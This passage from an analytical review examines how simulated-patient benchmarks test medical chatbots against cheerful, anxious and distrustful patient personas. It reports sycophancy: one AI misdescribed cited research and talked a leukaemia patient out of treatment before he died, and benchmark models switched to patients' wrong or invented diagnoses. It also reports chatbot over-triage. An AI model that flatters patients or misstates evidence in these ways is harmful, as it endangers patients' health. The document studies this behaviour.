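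A test with a simulated patient may not reward these skills. PatientSim's case records have items for occupation and exercise, but none for what the patient has recently become unable to do. Unless the notes on the present illness mention it, the patient model has to invent an answer to the question about last week, and its persona makes a cheerful answer more likely. An invented answer such as "Oh, I'm still doing everything" would then penalise the doctor model for asking a good question. Researchers could prevent this by adding such facts to the case record and letting the persona change only how the patient talks about them.

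### Whether the illness can still be found

If a simulated patient hides too much, the case becomes unsolvable, and the script is the reason the diagnosis is missed. In one MedDialBench case, a patient with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, conceals his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The doctor models diagnose bleeding after an extraction. Luo and colleagues call this the correct interpretation of an incomplete picture and blame the models' questioning rather than their reasoning. Blaming the questioning is fair only if some reasonable question would have brought out the hidden facts. Luo and colleagues used a cooperative patient to check that each case was solvable, so a case could pass the check and still be unsolvable when the patient hides facts.

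For the cheerful patient, the best estimate of what a doctor could find comes from the clinicians who interviewed the same simulated patients in PatientSim. They diagnosed 11 of the 16 correctly, and GPT-4o mini diagnosed 6. At most 6 of the clinicians' 11 correct diagnoses were for patients the model also got right, so the clinicians correctly diagnosed at least 5 of the 10 patients it missed.

Comparing scores for neutral and overly positive patients leads to a similar conclusion. The clinicians lost about 15 points and the model lost 33. If the clinicians' loss came from the information the script removed, the script accounts for a little under half of the model's loss, and the model's own weaknesses account for the rest. This split is rough because the groups were small and had different cases.

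The clinicians' score is a flawed estimate for several reasons. Their screen showed the patient's assigned persona, so they knew in advance that "mild" might mean severe. It also showed clinical information, which would have been a further advantage if it went beyond the age, sex and means of arrival that the model received. Each clinician saw 27 patients with only five diseases among them, and may have come to expect those five. On the other hand, the clinicians could name only three diagnoses, while the model could name five. Only one clinician saw each patient, so a case that clinician missed may still have been solvable.

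Their interviews with overly positive patients were also longer, at about 20 turns, whereas the model stopped after about 14, with more than half of its 30 questions unused. *Think Like a Doctor* criticizes PatientSim's patients for revealing too much, which supports the view that the information was often available, although the criticism is about the simulator in general and not this persona specifically.

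A more reliable check would be to put a fixed list of direct questions to each simulated patient before the test and show the answers to clinicians who don't know the persona. If most of them can name the disease, the case is solvable, and a doctor model that misses it has either failed to ask the right questions or failed to use the answers. If they can't, the researchers can loosen the script or score only the advice. A case with no findable diagnosis can still have a right answer about urgency. For example, a 61-year-old with pressure in his chest should go to hospital even if the doctor model can't diagnose a heart attack.

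### Playing down symptoms and denying them

MedDialBench's patient in "complete denial" might seem to be a stronger version of the cheerful one. The average drops of 10.3 points for denial and 5.9 for "partial understanding", the moderate level of the same scale, both owe a lot to one model:

| Doctor model | Drop with partial understanding (points) | Drop with complete denial (points) |
|---|---|---|
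| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 3.5 | 7.0 |

Without DeepSeek V3.2, the averages would be about 4 and 8 points. The drop with denial was statistically significant for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, and the drop with partial understanding was significant only for DeepSeek V3.2.

These figures are probably weak evidence about cheerful patients. The scale measures health cognition, or how well patients understand their illness, and Luo and colleagues base it on research into low health literacy. They describe the behaviour only as "denying findings". Their paper includes sample scripts for fabricating and withholding but none for denial alone, so it is unclear whether the patient denies having a symptom, denies that it matters or rejects the diagnosis. Partial understanding has even less to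 do with cheerfulness, since a patient can misunderstand an illness and be very worried about it.

The overly positive patient's behaviour appears under other labels in MedDialBench. In the positional vertigo case, the *withholding* script has the man play down his nausea and vomiting, while the *fabricating* script has him deny at first that he vomited. Fabricating lowered average accuracy by more than twice as many points as withholding, so the estimated drop in accuracy for an overly positive patient could be quite different depending on which script is the closer match.

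A patient who plays down chest pain as "a bit of tightness" still gives the doctor something to follow up, whereas one who denies it does not. The cheerful patient should therefore be easier to diagnose if the doctor keeps asking questions, but his manner gives the doctor less reason to do so.

He may also offer a harmless explanation, as the man with the heart attack does when he mentions gardening. In MedDialBench, denial with fabricated symptoms lowered average accuracy by 41.4 points, the largest drop of any combination, compared with 18.8 points for denial with withholding. The man probably did go gardening, so he hasn't fabricated anything. Although none of these studies tests this, a true but irrelevant explanation might fill the gap left by a missing symptom much as a fabricated symptom would.

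### Why real patients understate their symptoms

Luo and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 to 81 per cent of patients reported withholding medically relevant information from clinicians. Leaving something out is different from calling a serious symptom mild. Research on heart attacks comes closer to studying how patients play down symptoms, but it mostly measures how long people wait before they seek help. This is an indirect sign of how serious they think their symptoms are, since someone who waits six hours may still describe the pain frankly on arrival.

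Some people delay seeking care because they don't recognise that they're having a heart attack. Canto, Shlipak and colleagues (2000), in *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Mortality Among Patients With Myocardial Infarction Presenting Without Chest Pain*, examined the records of about 435,000 US patients with confirmed heart attacks. A third had no chest pain when they reached hospital. These patients arrived an average of 7.9 hours after their symptoms began, compared with 5.3 hours for those with chest pain. Doctors identified a heart attack on admission in 22 per cent of the patients without chest pain and 50 per cent of the others. A patient like this may report tiredness and nausea accurately, without playing anything down, and the doctor needs to know that these can be symptoms of a heart attack.

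Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Luepker, Raczynski and colleagues (2000), in *Effect of a Community Intervention on Patient Delay and Emergency Medical Service Use in Acute Coronary Heart Disease*, ran an 18-month campaign in ten US communities to teach people the symptoms and urge them to act quickly. The median delay fell slightly from 140 minutes, but it fell just as much in ten similar communities without the campaign.

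Cost also contributes to delay, at least in the United States. Smolderen, Spertus and colleagues (2010), in *Health Care Insurance, Financial Concerns in Accessing Care, and Delays to Hospital Presentation in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, studied 3,721 heart attack patients. Among the uninsured, 49 per cent took more than six hours to reach hospital, compared with 45 per cent of insured patients who worried about the cost of care and 39 per cent of insured patients who did not. Delay was common even in the last group, so most of it evidently has other causes.

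PatientSim's script for the overly positive patient attributes the understatement to a "positive outlook", but other scripts give different motives. *DischargeBench* describes its minimiser as having "breezy self-sufficiency", which is closer to stoicism, and the Diagnosis Avoider in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) pushes for a milder diagnosis out of fear and financial or practical worry. PatientSim's highly confused patient may also play down symptoms "out of fear of a diagnosis", but that instruction belongs to the confusion axis and doesn't affect the overly positive persona.

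The motive matters because it changes what the doctor model should do. The examples below are invented.

| Reason | What the patient might say | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | "It'll pass, these things always do." | Ask what has changed since last week |
| Stoicism | "I don't like to make a fuss." | Ask what he has had to stop doing, and tell him he isn't wasting anyone's time |
| Fear | "It can't be my heart. It just can't." | Acknowledge the fear and explain that early treatment limits the damage |
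| Cost | "I'm not paying for an ambulance for heartburn." | Ask what is stopping him, and explain what waiting could cost his health |
| Not recognising the symptom | "I'm just worn out and a bit sick." | Ask about other signs, and explain that a heart attack may not cause chest pain |

A doctor model that does well with PatientSim's cheerful patient has shown at most that it can handle the motive in the first row. Researchers could test the other motives by changing only the motive and keeping the case record and the understated facts the same. They would also need to continue the conversation past the diagnosis, because a frightened or uninsured patient may accept that he is having a heart attack and still refuse to call an ambulance.

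## The overanxious patient

PatientSim's overanxious patients seemed easier to diagnose. GPT-4o mini correctly diagnosed 16 of the 17, compared with 17 of 24 neutral patients, and the clinicians also did best with them. The model's higher accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.11 by Fisher's exact test). Even a real difference wouldn't show that the model handles anxious patients well, because nearly every patient in the test was seriously ill.

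### A test with no harmless illnesses

Kyung and colleagues chose five diseases that are common in emergency departments and that a doctor can recognise from the history alone, which is sensible for a test of history-taking. But the hospital admitted 96 per cent of the patients, and nobody in the set has a panic attack, indigestion or a pulled muscle, so a doctor model that assumes the worst is nearly always right. The test also can't detect over-triage, which means sending patients to more urgent care than they need.

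The invented figures below show what such a test leaves out. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot about chest discomfort, and 20 are having heart attacks while 80 have something harmless. The chatbot tells each person to go to hospital or stay at home. It then gets the same 100 cases with every patient overanxious, and sends more of them to hospital.

| Invented example | Neutral patients | Overanxious patients |
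|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks sent to hospital (of 20) | 14 | 19 |
| Harmless cases kept at home (of 80) | 64 | 32 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 51 |

Sensitivity, the share of serious cases the chatbot catches, rises from 70 to 95 per cent. Specificity, the share of harmless cases it keeps at home, falls from 80 to 40 per cent. A researcher who tested only the 20 heart attacks would report a 25-point gain, about the size of the gain in PatientSim, and would miss the 32 extra people sent to hospital unnecessarily.

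The extra caution may still be worthwhile. Here the chatbot makes about six needless referrals for each additional heart attack it catches, and many doctors would accept that. But heart attacks are probably much rarer among people who consult a chatbot at home. If only 2 in 100 were having one, the same change would lead to about 78 needless referrals for each additional heart attack caught. To measure this tradeoff, researchers could pair each serious case with a harmless one that starts with the same complaint, and run both with anxious and neutral patients.

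The mix of cases may not be the only reason for PatientSim's result. Overanxious patients gave the doctor model roughly 43 words per reply, compared with 23 for neutral patients, so they may have revealed more. Longer replies alone can't explain the result, though, because overly positive patients also said more than neutral ones and were the hardest to diagnose. The simulated patient may also have revealed the diagnosis by saying it feared the disease named in its prompt. Researchers could check for this by searching the transcripts for patients who name their disease before the doctor model does.

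### Exaggeration, new worries and requests for reassurance

In PatientSim's script, the overanxious patient exaggerates real symptoms, adds new worries and keeps asking for reassurance. These behaviours can affect a doctor model in different ways.

Amplifying a symptom makes it sound worse but doesn't hide it. A patient who describes "agony" down her left arm has still told the doctor model where the pain is. The model can correct for some of the exaggeration by asking about events, such as whether the pain woke her or stopped her from walking to the shop.

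A patient can express a new worry as a question ("Is it a stroke?"), which gives the doctor model a possibility to consider, or as a symptom ("my legs are tingling"), which gives it a finding. If the tingling isn't in the case record, the patient's behaviour resembles MedDialBench's fabricating condition, which lowered the accuracy of the five models by 19 to 31 points. Luo and colleagues themselves write that an anxious patient may fabricate or exaggerate complaints. They cite research that found exaggeration or fabrication in 15 to 50 per cent of clinical assessments, depending on the context. That range isn't specific to anxious patients and doesn't separate exaggeration from fabrication, so it can't show how often anxious people make up symptoms.

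A worried patient usually believes what she says and is often right about what she feels, so worry is different from fabrication. Because anxiety can cause a racing heart, a tight chest, breathlessness and tingling, a doctor can consider it as an explanation when a real patient reports tingling. In a simulation, the language model may have added the tingling to fit the persona, without any underlying cause. Researchers could avoid this by listing the physical effects of anxiety in the case record.

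Two MedDialBench cases suggest that invented symptoms mislead models more than exaggerated ones. In the vertigo case, where the fabricating patient exaggerated but invented no symptoms, all five models made the right diagnosis. In the drug-reaction case, where the patient invented symptoms and was also in denial, four of the five wrongly diagnosed meningitis. Two cases are weak evidence, but a doctor can probably correct an exaggeration more easily than an invention, because further questions can uncover the true version of a real symptom.

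Requests for reassurance take up time, but PatientSim's doctor model used fewer than half of its 30 rounds with overanxious patients. The harder problem is deciding what to say. Under its prompt, the model should offer reassurance "when appropriate" and avoid premature diagnoses. If a patient asks in her second message whether she is dying, the model has to respond kindly without claiming to know the answer. PatientSim scores only the final list of diagnoses, so a model could handle this badly without lowering its score.

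### Too much caution and too little

A chatbot can fail an anxious patient by assuring her that nothing is wrong before it has asked enough questions, by sending her to hospital for a pulled muscle, or by agreeing that she has the disease she fears.

The first two errors can occur in the same product. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients on when to seek care, cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8 per cent of non-urgent cases suitable for care at home and under-triaged 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies. Making the chatbot more cautious across the board would probably reduce under-triage but increase over-triage. These figures aren't specific to anxious patients, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format can change such rates considerably.

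### Agreeing with the patient's diagnosis

*The Patient Is Always Right?*, a 2026 study, opens with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In 2025, an AI model wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son obtained opinions from two doctors whose research the model had cited and misdescribed, but Riley still refused treatment. He eventually relented, but too late, and died of the cancer.

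*The Patient Is Always Right?* tests how often a patient's mistaken belief changes a model's diagnosis. The doctor model reads a complete case, written in the first person, and ranks five possible diagnoses. The patient then argues for one belief over three turns without adding any symptoms or test results, so a change of diagnosis can't be a response to new evidence. Of the 1,391 cases, 527 come from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 864 come from DiagnosisArena, a harder set based on case reports. The researchers ran each conversation five times, with Qwen3.5-27B as the patient.

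The patient's belief could be the correct diagnosis, a wrong one that is close to it, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented disease. Four of the six personas argue for the belief:

- **Anxious Self-Researcher:** has been up all night reading health forums and is scared, but not confrontational.
- **Diagnosis Avoider:** can't face the model's diagnosis and pushes for one that sounds more manageable.
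- **Cross-AI Challenger:** says that other AI systems gave a different answer.
- **Rare Disease Claimer:** has seen many doctors, feels dismissed by them and has settled on a diagnosis after months of research.

The other two are controls in which the patient doesn't propose a disease. In Neutral Follow-Up, the patient accepts the diagnosis and asks practical questions, while in Generic Disagreement they say only that something doesn't feel right.

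Across the nine models, the patient's wrong belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations, and in 32.1 per cent when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. In another 19.5 per cent, the model switched to a third diagnosis. Models adopted the Rare Disease Claimer's belief 43.0 per cent of the time, by far the highest rate of any persona. The averages for the other three, including the two frightened personas, were between 12.6 and 21.9 per cent.

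The table shows how often each model had changed its leading diagnosis after three turns. The "wrong disease" column combines the four personas that argue for a belief and covers only wrong beliefs close to the correct diagnosis. The last column shows how much accuracy the models lost in those conversations on the MedQA cases.

| Doctor model | Practical questions (%) | Doubt alone (%) | Wrong disease (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
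|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 48.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2 | 63.3 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7 | 40.5 | 48.3 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2 | 91.5 | 79.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 21.7 |

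Every model except MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis more often in response to doubt alone than to an argument for a particular disease. This may be because a model can check a named disease against the case, whereas "are you sure?" suggests only that its answer was wrong. An overanxious patient who keeps asking for confirmation could therefore change the model's diagnosis without proposing another. Most of the changes came after the first objection, so the first "are you sure?" may matter more than the later ones.

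Sycophancy explains only part of this movement. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0 per cent of conversations when the patient argued for an invented disease, and in 20.2 per cent when the patient only asked practical questions. When the patient argued for the invented disease, the model adopted it in 2.8 per cent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted one, whereas Gemma-3-27B did so half the time. MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma-3-27B with further medical training, did so in 26.2 per cent.

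A patient's fear can also push a chatbot towards a milder diagnosis. In one conversation, Gemma correctly diagnosed a 60-year-old glass worker with silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The patient, playing the Diagnosis Avoider, replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", an invented disease that sounded "less... final". Gemma immediately ranked Vorliera syndrome first, and by the next turn its confidence in silicosis had fallen to 2. A patient's fear is therefore not enough to predict whether a chatbot will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

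A model that never revised its diagnosis would fail the anxious patients who are right. When the patient named the correct disease, models moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 51.9 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) of conversations. Claude had fewer diagnoses to fix because more of its initial ones were correct, so its low figure isn't necessarily a weakness. Every model except Mistral-7B adopted correct beliefs more often than wrong ones. However, Gemma-3-27B adopted correct beliefs only 1.4 percentage points more often than close wrong ones, so its corrections may reflect a tendency to agree with the patient more than medical reasoning.

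The study measures sycophancy well, but it does not measure over-triage. The researchers chose beliefs by how far they were from the correct diagnosis, not by how serious they were, so the Anxious Self-Researcher may fear an illness milder than the real one. The doctor models also received every fact at the start, often in clinical language that a frightened patient wouldn't use, and they ran with extended reasoning off.

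### Kinder answers without better questions

Emotional patients can also change how a doctor model talks to them. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAQuE, a benchmark that makes simulated patients more realistic in steps. It starts with a basic patient, then limits each reply to three facts, then makes the language vaguer and more colloquial. Finally it adds "noise", which means poor memory or understanding and emotions such as worry, frustration and pessimism. GPT-4o mini played both the doctor and the patient, and also scored coverage and empathy.

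| Patient | Diagnostic accuracy | Information coverage | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.576 | 0.513 | 0.415 |
| With limited disclosure | 0.568 | 0.438 | 0.414 |
| With varied language as well | 0.520 | 0.397 | 0.434 |
| With emotion and other noise as well | 0.514 | 0.395 | 0.717 |

From the first row to the last, empathy rose sharply while accuracy and coverage fell. Nearly all of that loss came before the last step, which made the patients emotional. That step raised empathy by 0.283 but lowered accuracy by only 0.006 and coverage by 0.002. The test can't isolate the effect of anxiety, because the last step mixes several emotions with confusion and poor memory.

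The empathy score also needs careful interpretation, because the rubric rewards gentle, reassuring questions that reduce the patient's anxiety, whether or not the reassurance is justified. "Please don't worry, this is very common. Does the pain spread anywhere?" could score well even if the patient were having a heart attack. Gong and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of seven people without medical training and found a correlation of 0.99 for empathy. This is good evidence that the judge's scores reflect what sounds kind to laypeople, but laypeople may be no better than the judge at telling whether reassurance is false.

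In a wider comparison, GPT-5 made all the diagnoses from interviews that other models conducted, so differences in accuracy came from the questions those models asked. Interviews by UltraMedical, a medical model, scored highest for empathy (0.877) but led to correct diagnoses only 54.0 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's interviews led to the highest accuracy, 69.2 per cent, but scored 0.522 for empathy. Researchers who test chatbots with anxious personas therefore need to score empathy and medical quality separately. Telling GPT-4o mini to cover a checklist of standard topics before finishing lowered its empathy score from 0.717 to 0.408 and also slightly reduced its accuracy.

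### Whether reassurance helps

Health anxiety is persistent, excessive worry about being or becoming ill. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment, addresses repeated reassurance-seeking as part of the problem. Reassurance brings relief, but the doubt returns and the person asks again, so each answer can strengthen the habit. A chatbot could make this worse because it can answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour. This applies mainly to people with lasting health anxiety. Someone frightened by a new symptom may need only one clear explanation, and PatientSim's script doesn't specify which kind of patient it describes.

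*Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health advice from language models, raises a similar concern about chatbots. It proposes labels for replies that recommend unnecessary medical visits, advise people to monitor themselves for unlikely problems or dwell on "what if" scenarios. It warns that advice to monitor symptoms may encourage compulsive checking and increase anxiety. Other labels cover replies that acknowledge a low risk or offer practical help with anxiety. These labels are useful for a judge model, but they describe only what the chatbot writes. A study would have to follow patients over time to show that over-cautious replies harm them.

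Safe medical advice often includes symptoms to watch for, but watching for symptoms can feed an overanxious patient's worry. Telling her to "keep an eye on your symptoms" gives her no clear point at which to stop checking. A short list of specific signs, with what to do about each, gives her much less to check and still protects her if the first judgement was wrong.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has strained a chest muscle and asks three times whether she is having a heart attack. After taking a proper history, a good chatbot might explain that the pain began when she lifted a heavy box and gets worse when she twists, which makes a strain more likely. It would also list the few changes that should prompt her to call an ambulance, and admit that it can't examine her. If she asks again and nothing has changed, it can acknowledge her worry and refer briefly to that explanation, without raising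 new diseases or promising certainty. By the third request, it could ask about the worry and suggest discussing it with her doctor if it keeps coming back. If she mentions a new symptom, it should resume taking her history.

*CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who says only "I feel dizzy." If the user has skipped a meal, recovers quickly and has no warning signs, brief advice on self-care may be enough. If one side of the body becomes weak, the user needs emergency help. The urgency of the advice should depend on these facts rather than on how much fear the message expresses. Researchers could test this by comparing the advice after the first and third requests for reassurance. It should stay the same unless the user has added a relevant fact.

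### When the anxious patient is seriously ill

A chatbot that gets better at calming anxious people may also mistake illness for anxiety more often. A panic attack and a heart attack can both cause chest pain, sweating and breathlessness, so an anxious manner makes the harmless explanation seem more likely. An anxious patient can also draw attention to the wrong disease, as may have happened with VeriSim's patient who had HIV but was terrified of cancer.

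Human doctors may face a similar risk. They more often find encounters with anxious patients difficult, and the doctors in the Rotterdam experiments diagnosed difficult patients less accurately. But those experiments did not test anxiety, so they don't show that doctors miss more disease in anxious people.

PatientSim is more informative about whether chatbots dismiss symptoms as anxiety than about over-triage. GPT-4o mini missed the disease in only one overanxious patient, so there is little sign that it dismissed these patients' symptoms. But the test made dismissal unlikely, because the patients had come to an emergency department and the model had five guesses, so it could list both a panic attack and a heart attack. A harder test would simulate a patient having a heart attack after a long history of panic attacks and several false alarms, and require the chatbot to decide whether she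 needs an ambulance.

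## The distrustful patient

A distrustful patient holds facts back during history-taking, so the doctor model has to explain why it is asking and return to questions the patient refused to answer. The patient also disputes the model's advice, and the model has to address these doubts without abandoning a correct recommendation.

The 45-year-old teacher with the heart attack makes both demands in one reply. She asks why the doctor needs the details and adds that a friend's chest pain was only a pulled muscle. PatientSim's diagnostic score can't show which demand a model failed to meet, but other tests come closer to doing so.

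### Drawing out what the patient withholds

In MedDialBench, Luo and colleagues test the first demand on its own, with a "reluctant" patient and, at the extreme level, a "withholding" one. The table shows how often each doctor model diagnosed the 85 cases correctly, with the models that asked the most questions at the top.

| Doctor model | Average turns (cooperative patient) | Cooperative (%) | Reluctant (%) | Withholding (%) |
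|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2 | 74.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.3 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 | 90.6 | 87.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 68.2 |

Reluctance had little effect on accuracy. No model's drop was statistically significant, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with reluctant patients than with cooperative ones. Withholding lowered accuracy for all five models, and the drop was statistically significant for DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

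Luo and colleagues base their view that longer questioning recovers withheld facts mainly on information coverage, and the accuracy figures for withholding alone barely support it. The two models that asked the most questions lost an average of 10.0 accuracy points and the two that asked the fewest lost 11.8, a difference of one or two cases. The pattern is clearer when the patient also dominated the conversation, with average losses of 10.6 and 15.3 points. But Qwen 3.5 Plus, which asked a moderate number of questions, lost only 5.9 points in both conditions, less than any other model. The five models also differ in many ways other than interview length. Running one model with a limit of 10 questions and then 20 would test the claim directly.

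The patients may also have disclosed hidden facts too easily. In the vertigo case, the patient is supposed to withhold 9 of the 15 facts until the doctor asks a direct question, explains the reason for asking and offers reassurance. If those nine had stayed hidden, coverage could not have exceeded 40 per cent. Across all the cases, withholding lowered average coverage only from about 76 to 68 per cent. If the other scripts hid a similar share, the doctor models recovered most of the hidden facts.

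The doctor models may have drawn out the sensitive facts by explaining themselves well, or the simulated patient may have disclosed them without waiting for an explanation. In the pilot tests, Luo and colleagues praised Claude Opus 4.5, playing the patient, for denying sensitive facts at first and then admitting them under persistent questioning, although persistence is not one of the script's three conditions for disclosure. A doctor model that only repeated its question might have earned the same score as one that gave a reason. Researchers could check the transcripts to see whether an explanation came before each disclosure.

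This matters because repeating a question and explaining the reason for it could have opposite effects on a real patient who suspects the doctor's motives. With the teacher, a good doctor model might explain that pain spreading to the arm makes a heart problem more likely, and ask about her arm. If she still refuses to answer, it can move on to something less sensitive and come back later with a different reason. It shouldn't delay urgent advice in the meantime, because severe chest pain that has lasted two hours is enough reason to call an ambulance, whatever she has left out.

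### What real patients keep to themselves

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 US adults in two online samples whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the younger sample, whose mean age was 36, 81.1 per cent had done so, compared with 61.4 per cent in the other, where everyone was 50 or older.

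These figures count anyone who has ever withheld something, even once, so they don't show that most patients do so in a given consultation. Elstein, a commentator, points out in AJMC's *Most patients have held back the truth from doctors, JAMA results show* that asking about "ever" could overstate the problem. The survey also covered seven things, none of them a symptom: diet, exercise, three kinds of undisclosed medicine use, failing to understand the clinician's instructions, and disagreeing with the recommendation. It therefore gives more support to a persona that hides taking someone else's prescription medicine than to one that hides arm pain.

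Disagreement was the most common item, and 45.7 per cent of the younger sample and 31.4 per cent of the older one had kept it to themselves. Real patients who doubt a doctor's advice may well say nothing. PatientSim's distrustful patient instead argues at every step, which at least gives the doctor model evidence of a problem. None of the tests described here includes a patient who politely hides disagreement, although a chatbot could miss that patient's doubts far more easily.

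The respondents' reasons for withholding information also differ from those in the script. Respondents could choose several reasons, and the most common was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which the younger sample gave for 82 per cent of the things they had withheld and the older sample for 64 per cent. The figures were 61 and 50 per cent for embarrassment, and 51 and 38 per cent for not wanting to seem a difficult patient. Reasons involving suspicion were less common. About a third didn't want the information in their medical record, and about one in eight feared that the clinician would tell their family.

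A patient who hides something out of shame needs a doctor model that asks without judging, while one who worries about the record needs to know who will see the answer. Chatbots might have an advantage with shame because they are fairly impersonal, and Elstein suggests that an "impersonal survey instrument" could make it easier for patients to disclose. They have no such advantage with privacy, because a patient may know even less about where a chatbot's records go than about where a doctor's records go.

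### Explaining a discharge plan to a patient who doubts it

*DischargeBench* tests the second demand, giving advice. The doctor model has a patient's hospital discharge note and must explain the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs before the patient goes home. The 320 cases, 20 from each of 16 disease categories, come from real hospital records. Each patient has one of five personalities: neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious, or a "minimizer" who plays down symptoms. Llama 3.3 70B plays all the patients; it was one of the few models that portrayed distrust well in PatientSim.

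The rules for the distrustful patient are close to PatientSim's and include challenges such as "How do you know that?" A second language model checks every turn and can correct the patient or make it try again, but never interferes with the doctor model.

After the conversation, the researchers remove the medical facts from the simulated patient's prompt, so that it can answer only from what the doctor model told it. The patient then answers six questions, on the diagnosis, hospital treatment, treatment still to come, follow-up visits, symptoms that should bring them back, and medicines and doses. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, compares each answer with the discharge note and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0. The average is the comprehension score. The judge also completes a 21-question checklist on whether the doctor model covered each topic.

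| Doctor model | Topics covered (0 to 1) | Comprehension (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.697 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.662 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.648 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.654 | 0.522 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.628 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.563 | 0.447 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.581 | 0.423 |

The topic scores understate how good the teaching was, because several checklist questions cover procedures that many patients never had. The comprehension score doesn't have this flaw.

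Every model had its lowest comprehension score with distrustful patients and its second lowest with anxious ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.55 to 0.29. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, varied least, between 0.51 and 0.59, so GPT-5.5's large lead over it almost disappeared with distrustful patients.

All eight models were tested on the same patients, so their agreement may reflect the cases rather than the distrust. Each personality has its own 64 cases, and the distrustful patients might have had more complicated discharge plans. But this is unlikely to account for most of GPT-5.5's drop, because Qwen3-4B explained the same plans and dropped by at most 0.08. The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because the doctor model's prompt includes the patient's personality, while a chatbot would normally have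 to detect the distrust itself.

Three physicians checked the judge on 25 conversations. On the comprehension answers, the judge's weighted kappa with the physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.82 among the physicians themselves. The judge's agreement is good enough to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.53, but not to separate models that differ by a few hundredths. The check wasn't broken down by personality, so it doesn't show how well the judge handles a hostile answer.

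The judge also checked everything the doctor models told the patients for dangerous advice. Harmful claims not covered by the discharge note made up between 0.01 per cent (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) and 1.1 per cent (MedGemma-4B) of all claims. These rates are probably too high, since the physicians confirmed only 17 of 35 claims the judge had labelled harmful.

### Misunderstanding or refusing to repeat

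A distrustful patient could get a low comprehension score because they didn't understand the diagnosis, or because they understood it but wouldn't repeat something they didn't believe. *DischargeBench* removes the medical facts before the six questions but keeps the personality. A patient instructed to doubt everything might answer "They claim it's pneumonia, but I'm not convinced", and it is unclear how the judge would mark that.

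The published results give some reason to suspect that distrustful patients refused to restate the diagnosis. For five of the eight models, the score with these patients was below 0.5, mostly because the patient didn't restate the diagnosis. A diagnosis is usually the simplest item in a discharge plan and much easier to remember than a list of doses, but it is also the item a distrustful patient is most likely to reject.

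The patient's refusal to name the diagnosis can't account for all of GPT-5.5's drop. With six questions, getting one completely wrong lowers the score by 0.17. In the conversations that the physicians checked, only about five questions applied to each case, so one wrong answer lowers the score by about 0.21. GPT-5.5 lost about 0.26, so the patient must have done worse on other questions as well. The small drop for Qwen3-4B also suggests that whether the patient refuses depends at least partly on what the doctor model does.

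Some of the loss comes from failed sessions. The checking model ended a session when the simulated patient repeatedly failed to play its part, and the software stopped any session that reached 100 turns. One or the other happened in 16.9 per cent of sessions with distrustful patients, 10.0 per cent with anxious ones and 2.2 per cent with neutral ones. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the simulated patient, but they still scored the sessions. For GPT-5.5, about 16 per cent of the distrustful sessions failed. Even if all of those had scored zero and the rest had matched the neutral patients' 0.80, the average would have been 0.67. Failed sessions can therefore explain at most half of the drop to 0.53.

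Researchers could easily settle much of this by taking the finished conversations with distrustful patients, removing both the personality and the medical facts from the prompt, and asking the six questions again. If the scores rose to the neutral level, the doctor model had conveyed the information and the persona had kept the simulated patient from repeating it. Researchers could also split each question into what the doctor model told the patient, whether the patient believes it, and what the patient intends to do. Separate answers would help them judge whether a patient is safe to send home, since a sceptical patient who takes the tablets probably is, but one who can recite the plan and intends to ignore it is not.

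*DischargeBench* suggests that the differences between models may come from persuasive strategies such as teach-back, in which patients explain the plan in their own words, though this is untested. Teach-back shows whether a patient has understood, but asking a distrustful patient to restate a diagnosis they reject could easily start another argument.

### Holding firm for five turns

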